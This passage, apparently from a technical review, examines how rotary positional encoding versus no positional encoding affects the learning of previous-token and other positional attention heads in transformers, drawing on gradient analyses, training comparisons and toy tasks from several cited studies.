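For a given attention pattern, this part is the same under every encoding. The encodings differ in the next step, from the logits to the queries and keys. For the query at position $i$, the gradient of the bias is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,k_j \;\;\text{(NoPE)}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,R^{\,j-i}k_j \;\;\text{(rotary)}$$

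Each row of $w_{ij}$ sums to zero, so without a positional encoding, any component shared by all the keys cancels, and only the differences between keys can move attention toward a position. Rotary encoding rotates the shared component by a different angle at each position, so it does not cancel.

### When all the tokens are identical

The clearest case is a sequence that repeats one token. Every head in a NoPE model then attends uniformly, whatever the values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the gradients of the bias and the loss with respect to these matrices are exactly zero.

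Suppose that token 4 in a rotary head attends almost evenly to four identical tokens. The gradient toward the previous-token pattern is proportional to the previous token's rotated key minus the average of the other three. In a pair of dimensions that rotates by 1 radian per token, this difference is 0.84 times as long as the key. In a pair that rotates by 0.01 radian per token, it is 0.007 times as long, and without rotation it is zero. The fast pairs therefore contribute most to this gradient, as they do to the attention pattern in the trained rotary heads.

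The paper's general result is weaker than this example. Gelberg and colleagues prove that a rotary head has a nonzero gradient toward some positional pattern. They choose $c_{ij}=a_{ij}-1/i$, the head's own departure from uniform attention. Lengthening the query vector makes that pattern sharper, so the gradient can't be zero. The pattern depends on the random starting weights and need not resemble that of a previous-token head.

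The result also concerns the bias, not the loss. When the values are identical, the output of a rotary head doesn't depend on its attention weights either, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its queries and keys is zero. A remark in the paper's appendix implies otherwise. The example shows that a rotary head can easily change its attention by position, but training on a sequence of identical tokens wouldn't cause it to.

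Rotary encoding gives the query a larger gradient once the tokens differ slightly. Suppose their vectors differ by order ε, where ε is small. Their values then also differ by about ε, so the benefit of attending to one token over another is of order ε, and so is the gradient on the logits, with or without rotary encoding. Without an encoding, the gradient on the query multiplies the logit gradient by differences between keys, which are also of order ε, so it is of order ε². Rotary encoding multiplies the logit gradient by differences between rotated keys, which don't shrink with ε, so the query gradient stays of order ε. If ε is 0.1, the query gradient is of order 0.01 without an encoding and 0.1 with rotary encoding.

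### How similarity passes through the layers

The main theorem of Gelberg and colleagues extends the argument from identical tokens to similar ones. It measures similarity by the spread of the vectors entering layer $l$:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \max_{j\le i}\big\|\bar x_i^{(l)}-x_j^{(l)}\big\|$$

where $\bar x_i^{(l)}$ is the average of the first $i$ vectors. If the spread at the first layer is at most some small enough ε, then with high probability over the random starting weights, every layer of a NoPE model satisfies three bounds. The spread is at most $C_1\varepsilon$, the absolute value of the positional bias is at most $C_2\varepsilon$, and the gradients of the bias with respect to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are at most $C_3\varepsilon$. The constants depend on the number of layers and heads but not on the length of the sequence.

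If the vectors entering a layer are similar, so are the keys, and the logits in a row differ from their average by at most a constant times Δ. The softmax weights are then nearly uniform, so the head's output is close to a plain average of the values.

Averaging can't increase the spread, because an average of points never lies further from a centre than the furthest of them. For example, the numbers 2, 8, 5 and 1 have running averages of 2, 5, 5 and 4. Both sets have a mean of 4, and the largest distance from it falls from 4 to 2. Slightly uneven attention adds only a correction of order Δ², because it multiplies an unevenness of order Δ by value differences of order Δ.

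However, the layer's weight matrices and feedforward network can increase the spread by stretching differences between vectors. The proof accounts for this with a constant factor per layer, and $C_1$ is this factor raised to a power that grows with depth. Even if each layer only doubled the bound, $C_1$ would be about 8 million for a 24-layer model. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound for very similar inputs or shallow networks, but not for a deep model with ordinary text.

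The premise that token embeddings start out close to uniform is also doubtful for real models. Gelberg and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that the embeddings' entries are random numbers with a small variance, but small vectors are not necessarily similar. In the model they train, an embedding has 896 entries with a typical size of 0.02, so its length is about 0.6. A normalization step then rescales each vector to a length of about 30 before the first attention layer, a fact the proof uses. Random vectors in 896 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so two different tokens end up about 42 apart.

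First-layer attention starts out fairly even because the query and key matrices are small, but positional learning is slow there because, without a positional encoding, a head can distinguish earlier tokens only by their identity. If the tokens are independent and random, every earlier position gets the same average weight, whatever the head's matrices are. A change that increases attention to the previous token in one sequence increases attention to a more distant token in another, so the gradients cancel across a batch even though they may be large for a single sequence.

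### Gradients at the start and losses afterwards

Gelberg and colleagues also measured these gradients directly, which avoids the doubts about the theorem's premise. In rotary and NoPE transformers at initialization, they computed the average size of the gradient toward attending to the current token and toward attending to the previous token. Both gradients were much smaller in the NoPE transformers, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

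The widening matters because a NoPE model can't form a previous-token head in the first layer and has to use a later one, where its disadvantage is greatest. The theorem doesn't predict the widening, since its bounds become looser with depth. A plausible cause is that repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions increasingly alike.

The training comparison used models with 494 million parameters, 24 layers and sequences of 1,024 tokens. Each model trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text over 16,000 steps. The NoPE model had a higher loss throughout, and its final perplexity was 23.77, compared with 21.72 for the rotary model.

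These results fit the theory but don't establish that slow positional learning causes the whole difference in loss. The gradient measurement covers only the start of training, while the loss reflects everything the model has learned. Tracking the attention weight on the previous token throughout both runs would connect the two measurements, but Gelberg and colleagues don't report this.

### Removing the rotation after training

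If positional encodings mainly help a model learn, removing them later should do little harm. To test this, Gelberg and colleagues removed the rotation from every layer of the rotary model after 14,000 steps, then trained the model for the remaining 2,000 steps at the same sequence length. They also tried removing the rotation halfway through training.

| Steps with rotary encoding | Steps without | Final perplexity |
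|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0 | 21.72 |
| 14,000 | 2,000 | 21.73 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 22.42 |
| 0 | 16,000 | 23.77 |

The second row is strong evidence that the NoPE model's poor result comes from training. That row's final model has no positional encoding, yet it predicts text almost exactly as well as the rotary model. A good NoPE solution therefore exists at this size, but 16,000 steps of training from scratch didn't reach it.

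A previous-token head learned with rotary encodings does not survive their removal. Its queries and keys are nearly constant, so without the rotation its logits are almost equal and its attention becomes almost uniform. The model has to build a replacement that gets its position information from the causal mask, and no replacement is possible in the first layer.

The rest of the circuit survives. Later layers still contain induction heads and other components that work best when each token carries information about its predecessor, so a head that starts to supply this information again lowers the loss immediately. In the model of Nichani and colleagues, the first layer's gradient was proportional to the second layer's small starting strength. After 14,000 rotary steps, the corresponding strength would no longer be small, and the token vectors are no longer random. This would explain a fast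 recovery, but the paper doesn't show the attention patterns of individual heads after the recovery, so we don't know whether the model rebuilds sharp previous-token heads or relies on blurred ones.

Rotary encoding evidently keeps helping long after the start of training. In the run with 8,000 rotary steps, removing the encoding halfway through training left about a third of the gap between the rotary and NoPE models, even with 8,000 more steps to recover. If the encoding were useful only for getting previous-token heads started, removing it then should have done little harm, because 8,000 steps should be enough for those heads to form. In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, a rotary head developed its shared direction within 200 steps, though on a task far simpler than language.

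The learning rate is a possible confound. The last 2,000 steps used a new schedule with a peak rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0003 in the original training. The fully rotary model stayed on its original schedule, so the new schedule may have hidden some of the harm from removing the rotation.

FriendliAI's *Why a control model exists*, a page describing a version of the language model Qwen3-0.6B, illustrates how large such an effect can be. The original model had a perplexity of 21.80 on a set of educational web text. The same further training lowered this to 16.88 without rotation and to 14.25 with rotation. This single comparison from a model page carries less weight than the controlled runs above. Still, it shows that a model without rotation should be compared with a rotary model that has had the same extra training, rather than with the original model.

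In larger tests, Gelberg and colleagues removed the rotation from SmolLM-360M, a small open model trained on 600 billion tokens. They recovered more than 95 percent of its benchmark performance with less than 5 billion tokens of further training. With longer retraining, its average score reached 53.4, compared with 53.1 originally. The recovery was fast, but here too, part of the final score may come from the additional data.

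Removing the rotation also improves retrieval beyond the training length. In one test, the model had to find one of four numbers hidden in a text twice as long as its training sequences. The 494-million-parameter rotary model never succeeded, the model trained without encodings succeeded 36 percent of the time, and the DroPE model 42 percent. On these longer texts, DroPE multiplies the logits by a tuned factor, about 1.29 at double length, to counteract the thinning of attention.

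Fixed-offset heads probably don't limit rotary models here. YaRN, a method for adapting rotary models to longer texts, slows the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions further but leaves the fast ones almost unchanged. When Gelberg and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a positional head kept nearly the same average attention pattern, while a head that matches content shifted its attention to different tokens.

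### A small first gradient and a long delay

The theory limits how fast positional attention can develop at the start of training, but it gives no lower bound on the total training time, because a small first gradient can grow quickly. In the earlier example with two multiplied weights, reducing both starting values tenfold made the first gradients ten times smaller but lengthened the wait by only about 43 percent. If positional attention grows similarly, even a very small initial gradient might cause only a moderate delay.

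The bounds are also looser when the starting weights are larger, because attention is then uneven from the start and a head's output no longer resembles a plain average. This wouldn't necessarily help fixed-offset heads form, because the unevenness would reflect token content and, as Zuo and colleagues found, can erase the similarity between neighbouring vectors.

The optimizer further weakens the link between gradient size and learning speed. In plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times smaller produces a step ten times smaller. Gelberg and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so making all the gradients ten times smaller would leave the steps almost unchanged. Positional learning can still be slow under AdamW, but only because the positional part of the gradient is small relative to noise or to the content-related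 part acting on the same weights.

Jha and Reagen (2026) show in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* that the optimizer changes how NoPE models handle position. They trained 350-million-parameter models with AdamW and two newer optimizers, Muon and NorMuon. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that it has roughly the same size in every direction, which gives weak directions in the gradient more influence. NorMuon adds a separate normalization for each neuron.

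They looked for where position is processed by measuring how much of the variation in a feedforward layer's activity depends on a token's position, before and after the layer's nonlinear step. An increase means the layer makes its representation more dependent on position. The table gives the layer with the largest increase for rare tokens in NoPE models, as a range over four feedforward widths. The perplexities are for the widest models.

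| Optimizer | Perplexity, rotary | Perplexity, NoPE | Increase | Peak layer without encoding (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 28.35 | 29.66 | 4.6% | 16 to 19 |
| Muon | 22.97 | 23.75 | 3.4% | 2 to 3 |
| NorMuon | 22.80 | 23.60 | 3.5% | 3 to 12 |

Muon concentrates position processing in the earliest layers, NorMuon spreads it out, and AdamW places it in the middle and later layers. The peaks are also much larger under Muon. In the narrowest models, the share of variation that depends on position rises by 0.82 at the peak layer under Muon, compared with 0.26 under AdamW.

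One would expect an early peak if the model first has to turn the causal mask's faint position signal into a usable form, as in the construction of Kazemnejad and colleagues. An early peak would also leave more layers to build and use a previous-token head. But Jha and Reagen measured feedforward layers, not attention, so the connection to fixed-offset heads is a conjecture.

Removing rotary encoding raised perplexity for every optimizer and width, by 3.4 to 3.9 percent with the two newer optimizers and by 3.1 to 6.6 percent with AdamW. The increase was smaller with Muon than with AdamW at three of the four widths. Each setting had only one run, so small differences are unreliable. The optimizer had a larger effect than the encoding, since Muon without rotary encoding did much better than AdamW with it. How quickly a NoPE model learns position therefore depends partly on the optimizer, an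 effect that analyzing the initial gradient alone can't capture.

### The gap in larger models

The difference between rotary and NoPE models remains after long training, which suggests that it does not come only from a slow start. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, compared models with 8 billion parameters after 750 billion tokens of pretraining and a round of fine-tuning. The rotary model had a validation loss of 1.52 and the NoPE model 1.58. The NoPE model also scored 0.9 to 4.1 points lower on all five standard benchmarks.

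The corresponding difference in loss was 0.09 in the 494-million-parameter models of Gelberg and colleagues. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) reports a gap of 0.14 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, with losses of 3.261 and 3.397. The three comparisons use different data and models, so they don't show how the gap changes with scale, but it persists after a few billion tokens. Either a NoPE model keeps learning positional patterns more slowly, or training leads to a solution that uses position less well.

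In *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, rotating different fractions of each query and key. Rotating about 10 percent of the dimensions gave nearly the same final loss as rotating all of them. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama-style model, whose heads have 64 dimensions, 10 percent is about three pairs. Rotating only one pair left the loss in the same higher range as rotating none.

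This fits the idea that a previous-token head needs a fast pair and a few others to suppress its repeated peaks. But Khan and colleagues report losses only for whole models, so other uses of position may explain the threshold.

Their NoPE models were also less stable. In one architecture, training broke down after tens of billions of tokens with every random seed. Raising the learning rate tenfold made this happen earlier, while lowering it tenfold avoided the breakdown but led to a higher loss. Normalizing the queries and keys also prevented it, but the models still ended with a higher loss than those with rotary encoding. Khan and colleagues suspect that very large gradients or weights caused the breakdown. One source of large weights could be that a NoPE head has to amplify small differences between neighbouring vectors to attend sharply, but they didn't test this.

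Developers have mostly responded by combining layers that use positional encodings with layers that don't (NoPE layers). Raschka notes in a guide to model architectures that recent models such as SmolLM3 and Arcee Trinity omit encodings only in selected layers. Yang and colleagues alternated rotary and NoPE layers in one model, then measured its attention on a task that required retrieving a sentence hidden in a long text. The rotary layers attended mainly to recent tokens, even more than in the fully rotary model, and gave almost no attention to the hidden sentence. The NoPE layers did most of the retrieval.

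The training procedure did not assign these roles. If rotary layers learn local patterns more easily, then learning the same patterns in the NoPE layers would reduce the loss less, and the gradient toward them would be weaker. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) finds a similar division within single layers. When half the heads were rotary and half had no encoding, the NoPE heads spread their attention more widely.

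## When position must compete or combine with token content

In natural text, a head can lower the loss by using token content as well as position, and gradient descent first strengthens whichever helps more at the start. In experiments by Musat and colleagues, for example, a direction that memorised token pairs grew first and weakened the gradient toward a previous-token head. In other tasks, a head must learn to combine position and content.

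### A content minimum and a positional minimum

Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, reduce the competition to two numbers. Their model is a single attention layer in which one trainable vector $w$ produces both the queries and the keys. In the main example there are two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with opposite position vectors $p$ and $-p$:

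$$z_1 = w^\top\Big(x_1 + \frac{p}{\sqrt d}\Big), \qquad z_2 = w^\top\Big(x_2 - \frac{p}{\sqrt d}\Big), \qquad s_{ij} = z_i z_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a token vector. The layer has no causal mask, and its output is the two-by-two table of attention weights. The target is a mixture of two such tables:

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(z^\star z^{\star\top}\big) + \omega\,\mathrm{softmax}\begin{pmatrix} a^2 & -a^2\\ -a^2 & a^2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad z^\star_i = w_\star^\top x_i$$

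The first table depends only on content, through a hidden vector $w_\star$. The second is the same whatever the tokens are. With $a = 1$, it assigns 88 percent of each token's attention to the token itself, which is fixed-offset attention at offset 0. The number ω sets the positional share of the target.

Two summary variables determine the average loss:

$$m = \frac{w^\top w_\star}{d}, \qquad e = \frac{w^\top p}{\sqrt d}$$

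Since $w$ has a fixed length, $m$ and $e$ are cosines that measure how well $w$ lines up with the content direction and the position vector, respectively. A content-based solution has $m = \pm1$ and $e = 0$, and a positional one has $m = 0$ and $e = \pm1$. For some values of ω and $a$, the loss has a minimum at each solution.

A random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to both directions, so $m$ and $e$ start at around $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d$ = 1,000. Reversing the sign of $w$ doesn't change any logit, so the gradient is zero at $m = e = 0$. Near that point, each variable grows exponentially at a rate given by the curvature of the loss in its direction, and the faster-growing one usually determines where training ends.

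In the target, only the content table involves $w_\star$, so $m$ grows at a rate proportional to $1-\omega$. With $a = 1$, $e$ grows faster as ω increases, because a larger ω makes the target put more attention on each token itself. Arnaboldi and colleagues predict that training switches from the content minimum to the positional one at ω ≈ 0.64.

The content minimum can have a lower loss than the positional one even when most of the target is positional. This is partly because aligning $w$ fully with $w_\star$ reproduces the content table exactly, leaving only the positional part of the target as error. Aligning $w$ fully with $p$ doesn't reproduce the positional table exactly, because each score is ±1 plus a random contribution from the token with a standard deviation of 1.

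At ω = 0.67, training tends to end in the positional minimum, even though the content minimum has lower loss, because the steepest direction from the start leads to the positional one. In simulations with $d$ = 1,000, most runs ended in the positional minimum and a few reached the content minimum.

Those exceptions occur because the dimension is finite. Suppose $m$ grows at 90 percent of the rate of $e$, and both start at $1/\sqrt d$. When $e$ is close to 1, a simple exponential estimate gives $m$ as 0.71 for $d$ = 1,000 and 0.50 for $d$ = 1,000,000. An initialization slightly closer to the content direction can reverse the outcome at $d$ = 1,000. The switch becomes sharper as $d$ grows.

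Arnaboldi and colleagues keep the strength of the positional encoding fixed, but their formulas imply the effect of changing it. The encoding affects the loss only through the average scores, $e$ and $-e$. Doubling the length of the position vectors would double these averages and quadruple the initial growth rate of $e$, while that of $m$ would stay the same. A stronger encoding would therefore make training favour position at smaller values of ω. It would also make the positional solution less noisy.

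Moving toward position early can slow training even when training doesn't get stuck there. For some values of ω and $a$, the only minimum is the content solution, but the loss initially falls fastest toward position. Gradient descent therefore moves toward $e = 1$, slows on a nearly flat stretch, and eventually turns toward the content solution.

In other cases, an encoding speeds up the escape from the starting point. The time this takes depends on the lowest power of $m$ or $e$ in the loss near zero. The number of examples needed grows as $d\log^2 d$ if that power is 2 and as $d^3$ if it is 4. For $d$ = 1,000, ignoring constants, this is about 48,000 examples compared with a billion. Arnaboldi and colleagues prove that adding an encoding can lower this power but never raise it. In one of their examples, it falls from 4 to 2, but the faster route can lead to a new positional minimum that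 is worse than the content minimum. In another, the loss rises in the positional direction, so the encoding gives no speed-up.

The idea of two competing minima comes from *A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024), which also found that the amount of data matters. For a given ω, attention is positional when there is little data and becomes content-based once the amount of data passes a threshold. In the setting of Arnaboldi and colleagues, every example is already new, so more data would not help a run that has settled in the worse minimum.

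Separate minima also depend on how the target is built. The target above averages two attention tables that have already been computed. If the target is a single table computed from tokens that already include position vectors, the best solution shifts smoothly from content to position as the positional share grows. A real head's task could resemble either case.

The model is quite different from a previous-token head. Because the position vectors are opposite and queries and keys share the same $w$, the position-position term always favours the token itself, so the only positional pattern the model can produce is offset 0. With only two tokens, it also can't show how a head separates one offset from its neighbours.

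### Measuring the distance between two words

A model must combine position and content when a task depends on where a particular word appears. In *Unpacking Positional Encoding in Transformers*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared positional encodings on such a task and on one that needs only content. A revised version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Deconstructing Positional Information*.

In the distance task, each sequence contains two trigger words, and the model must output the number of positions between them. In the counting task, it must output how many words from a fixed set of 10 to 30 appear anywhere in the sequence. The models have six layers with 16 heads each and handle sequences of up to 128 tokens. Each was trained with the AdamW optimizer on 70 percent of the examples. The distance task has 100,000 examples in total.

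Rotary encoding had the highest accuracy on the distance task, ahead of absolute position vectors, T5-style bias, ALiBi and NoPE. The table shows test accuracy for rotary encoding, NoPE and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA). In MLA, each logit is the sum of a rotated part and an unrotated part.

| | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 92.64% | 69.43% |
| NoPE | 3.51% | 77.69% |
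| MLA | 88.34% | 97.41% |

These scores were measured after 100 passes through the data on the distance task and 150 on the counting task. A low score could mean that a model learned slowly or that its solution worked only on the training sequences. The very low NoPE score fits the slow positional learning described in the previous section, but the experiment doesn't show whether longer training would have raised it.

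The distance task differs considerably from fixed-offset attention because the offset is the answer and changes from one sequence to the next. A head that always attends to the previous token would contribute little, since a useful head has to respond to both the identity of a trigger and its distance.

### Why multiplying content by position might help

With T5-style bias or ALiBi, the logit is a content score plus a number that depends on the offset. If a trigger's content score is 3 higher than an ordinary word's, its logit is also 3 higher than that word's would be at the same offset, whatever the offset is. In a rotary head with a single pair of dimensions, that advantage becomes $3\cos(\theta\Delta)$ at offset Δ, so it changes with distance. Gu and colleagues argue that this direct interaction between content and position makes it easier to learn to combine them.

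The softmax makes the contrast less sharp, because it turns the sum into a product:

$$e^{\,q_i^\top k_j + b_\Delta} = e^{\,q_i^\top k_j}\; e^{\,b_\Delta}$$

With an additive bias, the attention weight on a trigger can also depend on its distance. Rotary encoding is therefore more likely to help by making a good combination of position and content easier to find in training than by making one possible.

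Gu and colleagues base their claim about speed on eigenvalues. Rotary encoding multiplies each entry in the table of content scores by a complex number of magnitude 1 that depends on the offset. They argue that this narrows the range of the table's eigenvalues, which they associate with faster and more stable optimization.

This argument has two problems. The speed of gradient descent depends on the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which the eigenvalues of a logit table don't determine. The proof also replaces all of a head's rotations with a single rotation at each offset, but a single rotation can't reproduce how two equally strong pairs cancel out when they are half a turn apart.

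The revised version adds an argument about the gradients on the logits between trigger words, summed over all examples with the same distance. Under rotary encoding, this sum is supposed to be positive, which gives some head a small initial advantage. The advantage grows as the gradient passes back through the layers, concentrating the positional work in one early head. Under ALiBi, the sum can be zero.

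The guarantee for rotary encoding holds only if

$$a\,\eta > C\,\chi$$

where $a$ is the smallest attention weight on the relevant trigger, η is the strength of the learning signal, $C$ is an upper bound on that strength, and χ is the greatest length of any row of attention weights, treated as a vector. A single weight can't be larger than the length of its own row, and η can't be larger than its upper bound. The left side can therefore never exceed the right, and the guarantee never applies.

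The result for ALiBi doesn't distinguish it from rotary encoding either. Its proof constructs pairs of examples with identical attention and opposite learning signals, so that their gradients cancel. Rotating the queries and keys would leave the attention patterns in each pair identical, so the same pairs would cancel under rotary encoding. Rotary encoding does better on the distance task in the experiments, but the theory doesn't yet explain why.

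### One early head does the positional work

Gu and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero to find where the models process position. In the rotary model trained on the distance task, accuracy collapsed when they removed a particular head in the first layer, but removing any other head made little difference. They call this the single-head deposit pattern, and it also appeared in an eight-layer model.

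The pattern depends on both the encoding and the task. The rotary model trained to count did not show it. On the distance task, models with T5-style bias, ALiBi or NoPE spread positional processing across many heads. The model with absolute position vectors was intermediate, with a few important heads in the early layers.

Further experiments suggest that one head is enough for this task, since accuracy stayed close to its best when only one or two heads used rotary encoding and the rest had none. Once one head can measure the distance, the others gain little from learning to do so, and their gradients toward it shrink. This could happen under any encoding, so it explains why redundant heads don't form but not why rotary models concentrate the work so strongly. They might do so because one head learns faster and solves the task before the others have made much progress.

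Adding absolute position vectors to the input of a rotary model spread the work more evenly in the first layer, but the concentration returned in deeper layers. Gu and colleagues then removed the position vectors from the activations, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with the damage from removing random vectors of the same length. Removing the position vectors did more damage at every layer in the model with only absolute vectors, but in the combined model the difference disappeared after the second layer.

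They conclude that rotary encoding suppresses the position directions in the activations and moves positional information into the query and key weights. The results could also mean something weaker, that the later layers don't need the added vectors because the rotations already give them the offset.

Concentration makes the model depend heavily on a single head. In MLA, by contrast, no head was indispensable, and it did far better on the counting task but about four percentage points worse on the distance task. MLA also compresses its queries and keys and used a different number of heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unrotated part.

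Rotary encoding, which did worse than NoPE on the counting task, can also make content and position hard to separate. *Decoupling The "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* finds that this entanglement can hurt performance when a decision needs separate matches on content and position. The paper's alternative encoding does far better than rotary encoding on a test that requires lookup by position alone or content alone. A fixed-offset head needs this separation, which rotary models achieve by learning nearly constant queries and keys.

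### When the attending token sets the offset

A task can depend on token content and still stay close to fixed-offset attention. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) used a task where the content of the attending token determines how far back it must attend. They trained a rotary transformer with 12 layers and one head per layer on sequences of 17 tokens, and computed the loss only on the answer after the last token.

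In the number task, a sequence has eight letter tokens followed by nine numbers. The last number is how many places the model must jump back. If it lands on another number, it jumps again, and the answer is the letter it reaches. Sequences require one to four jumps, or hops. If the last number were always 1, and the token before it were a letter, the task would reduce to copying the previous token.

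The letter task has the same structure, but the hops depend on matching letters, regardless of distance. Most tokens near the end are pairs of letters, and the second letter of a pair matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. The path ends at a pair made of a letter and a number, which is the answer.

Urrutia and colleagues classify heads by swapping earlier tokens. A head is positional if its attention weights stay at the same positions after the swap, and symbolic, or attending by content, if they move with the tokens. A head with uniform attention scores high on both the positional and symbolic measures, as all heads do at the start of training. A head counts as pure once one score has settled at a high value and the other at a low one.

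Accuracy reached its maximum only after pure heads had formed. The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones. On the number task, the positional heads appeared one after another, and accuracy rose in the same order, first on one-hop sequences and last on four-hop ones.

The path of information through a four-hop sequence explains the order. In the first layer, the last number on the path attends to the letter it points to and copies it. In the second layer, the number that points to this position copies the letter. The letter moves one hop closer to the end of the sequence in each layer and reaches the final token in the fourth. The final token attends to the right position before the fourth layer, but the letter hasn't arrived there yet.

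Each extra hop therefore needs another positional head in a later layer. One-hop sequences need only one head, so performance on them can improve first. A second head can't help with two-hop sequences until an earlier head has moved the letter to a position where the second can read it. This resembles the model of Nichani and colleagues, where the first layer's gradient depended on whether the second layer could use its output. Symbolic heads in the later layers carry the answer to the output, and they form early enough not to delay learning.

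On the letter task, accuracy for all four hop counts rose almost together. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the last-layer head, which every sequence needs and which became pure last. Both tasks have the same hop counts, so the number of hops alone can't explain the difference.

This account rests mainly on timing in one trained model per task. Blocking individual heads at intermediate stages of training would be a stronger test. Still, the steps show that how long a positional head takes to form can depend on other heads as well as on its own encoding. A curve of average accuracy would hide these separate delays and show only a gradual improvement.

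The rotary frequencies also differ between the tasks. In the first four layers of the number model, the average frequency in use is between 0.87 and 1 radian per token, similar to the fast pairs in previous-token heads. From the sixth layer on, it is about 0.005. In the letter model, it is 0.087 in the first layer and at most 0.012 in every later layer.

### Which mechanism survives longer sequences

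Urrutia and colleagues show how a head with one rotary pair could perform either operation. For numbers, the head uses the fixed-offset construction from earlier, except that the attending token chooses the offset $k$. For letters, it spaces the eight letters evenly around a circle, $\omega_8 = 2\pi/8$ radians apart, and looks for the matching angle. With $c$ for a letter's place on the circle and Δ for the offset, the logits are

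$$\cos\big(\theta(\Delta-k)\big) \;\;\text{(number)}, \qquad \cos\big(\omega_8(c_{\text{key}}-c_{\text{query}})+\theta\Delta\big) \;\;\text{(letter)}$$

The number head needs θ large enough to separate neighbouring positions, while the letter head works best with θ close to zero because distance then barely affects the match.

They then bound the gap between the highest and second-highest logit at sequence length $n$. For the number head, the gap is at most the smaller of $1-\cos\theta$ and $2\pi^2/n^2$, because within $n$ steps any fixed rotation returns to within $2\pi/n$ radians of an earlier angle. For the letter head, the bound is $1-\cos(\omega_8-n\theta)$. The table uses frequencies of 0.8 for numbers and 0.0027 for letters, close to those in the third layer of the trained models.

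| Sequence length | Largest possible gap, number head | Largest possible gap, letter head |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.261 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.204 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.130 |

Keeping a margin of 5 at length 100 would require multiplying the logits by at least 2,500 for numbers, but possibly by as little as 38 for letters.

The trained models differed in the same direction. Urrutia and colleagues lengthened the sequences by adding tokens before the part that contains the answer, which left the correct hops unchanged. The letter model stayed above 90 percent accuracy up to length 850, fifty times the training length, while the number model barely generalised.

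The one-pair construction doesn't fully explain either result. With θ = 0.0027, a wrong letter next to the right one on the circle would line up perfectly with the query at an offset of about 291. The trained letter model stayed accurate well beyond that length, so it must use slower pairs or combine several pairs.

The number model did much worse than the rotary heads of Singh and colleagues, which copied the token two places back with perfect accuracy at three times the training length. One difference is that the number model needs several lookups in a row. If each of four lookups succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole path succeeds 66 percent of the time. Each of the number model's heads also has to handle many offsets instead of one.

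Heavy use of the fastest pairs may add to the problem. A pair that rotates 0.866 radian per token peaks again almost exactly 29 tokens beyond the target, a distance that never occurs in the 17-token training sequences.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of the tasks to three large language models with reasoning switched off. The table shows the models' accuracy as the number of tokens to search increases.

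| Model | Number task, 12 tokens | Number task, 100 tokens | Letter task, 12 tokens | Letter task, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about rotary encoding. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the encodings these models use. The selection of models also favoured the letter task, because Urrutia and colleagues kept only those that scored at least 85 percent on it at 16 tokens and set no minimum for the number task. A longer list also allows larger numbers, so the model may have to count back further as well as ignore more tokens. A fixed-offset head only has to ignore more tokens, because its offset stays the same however long the text becomes.
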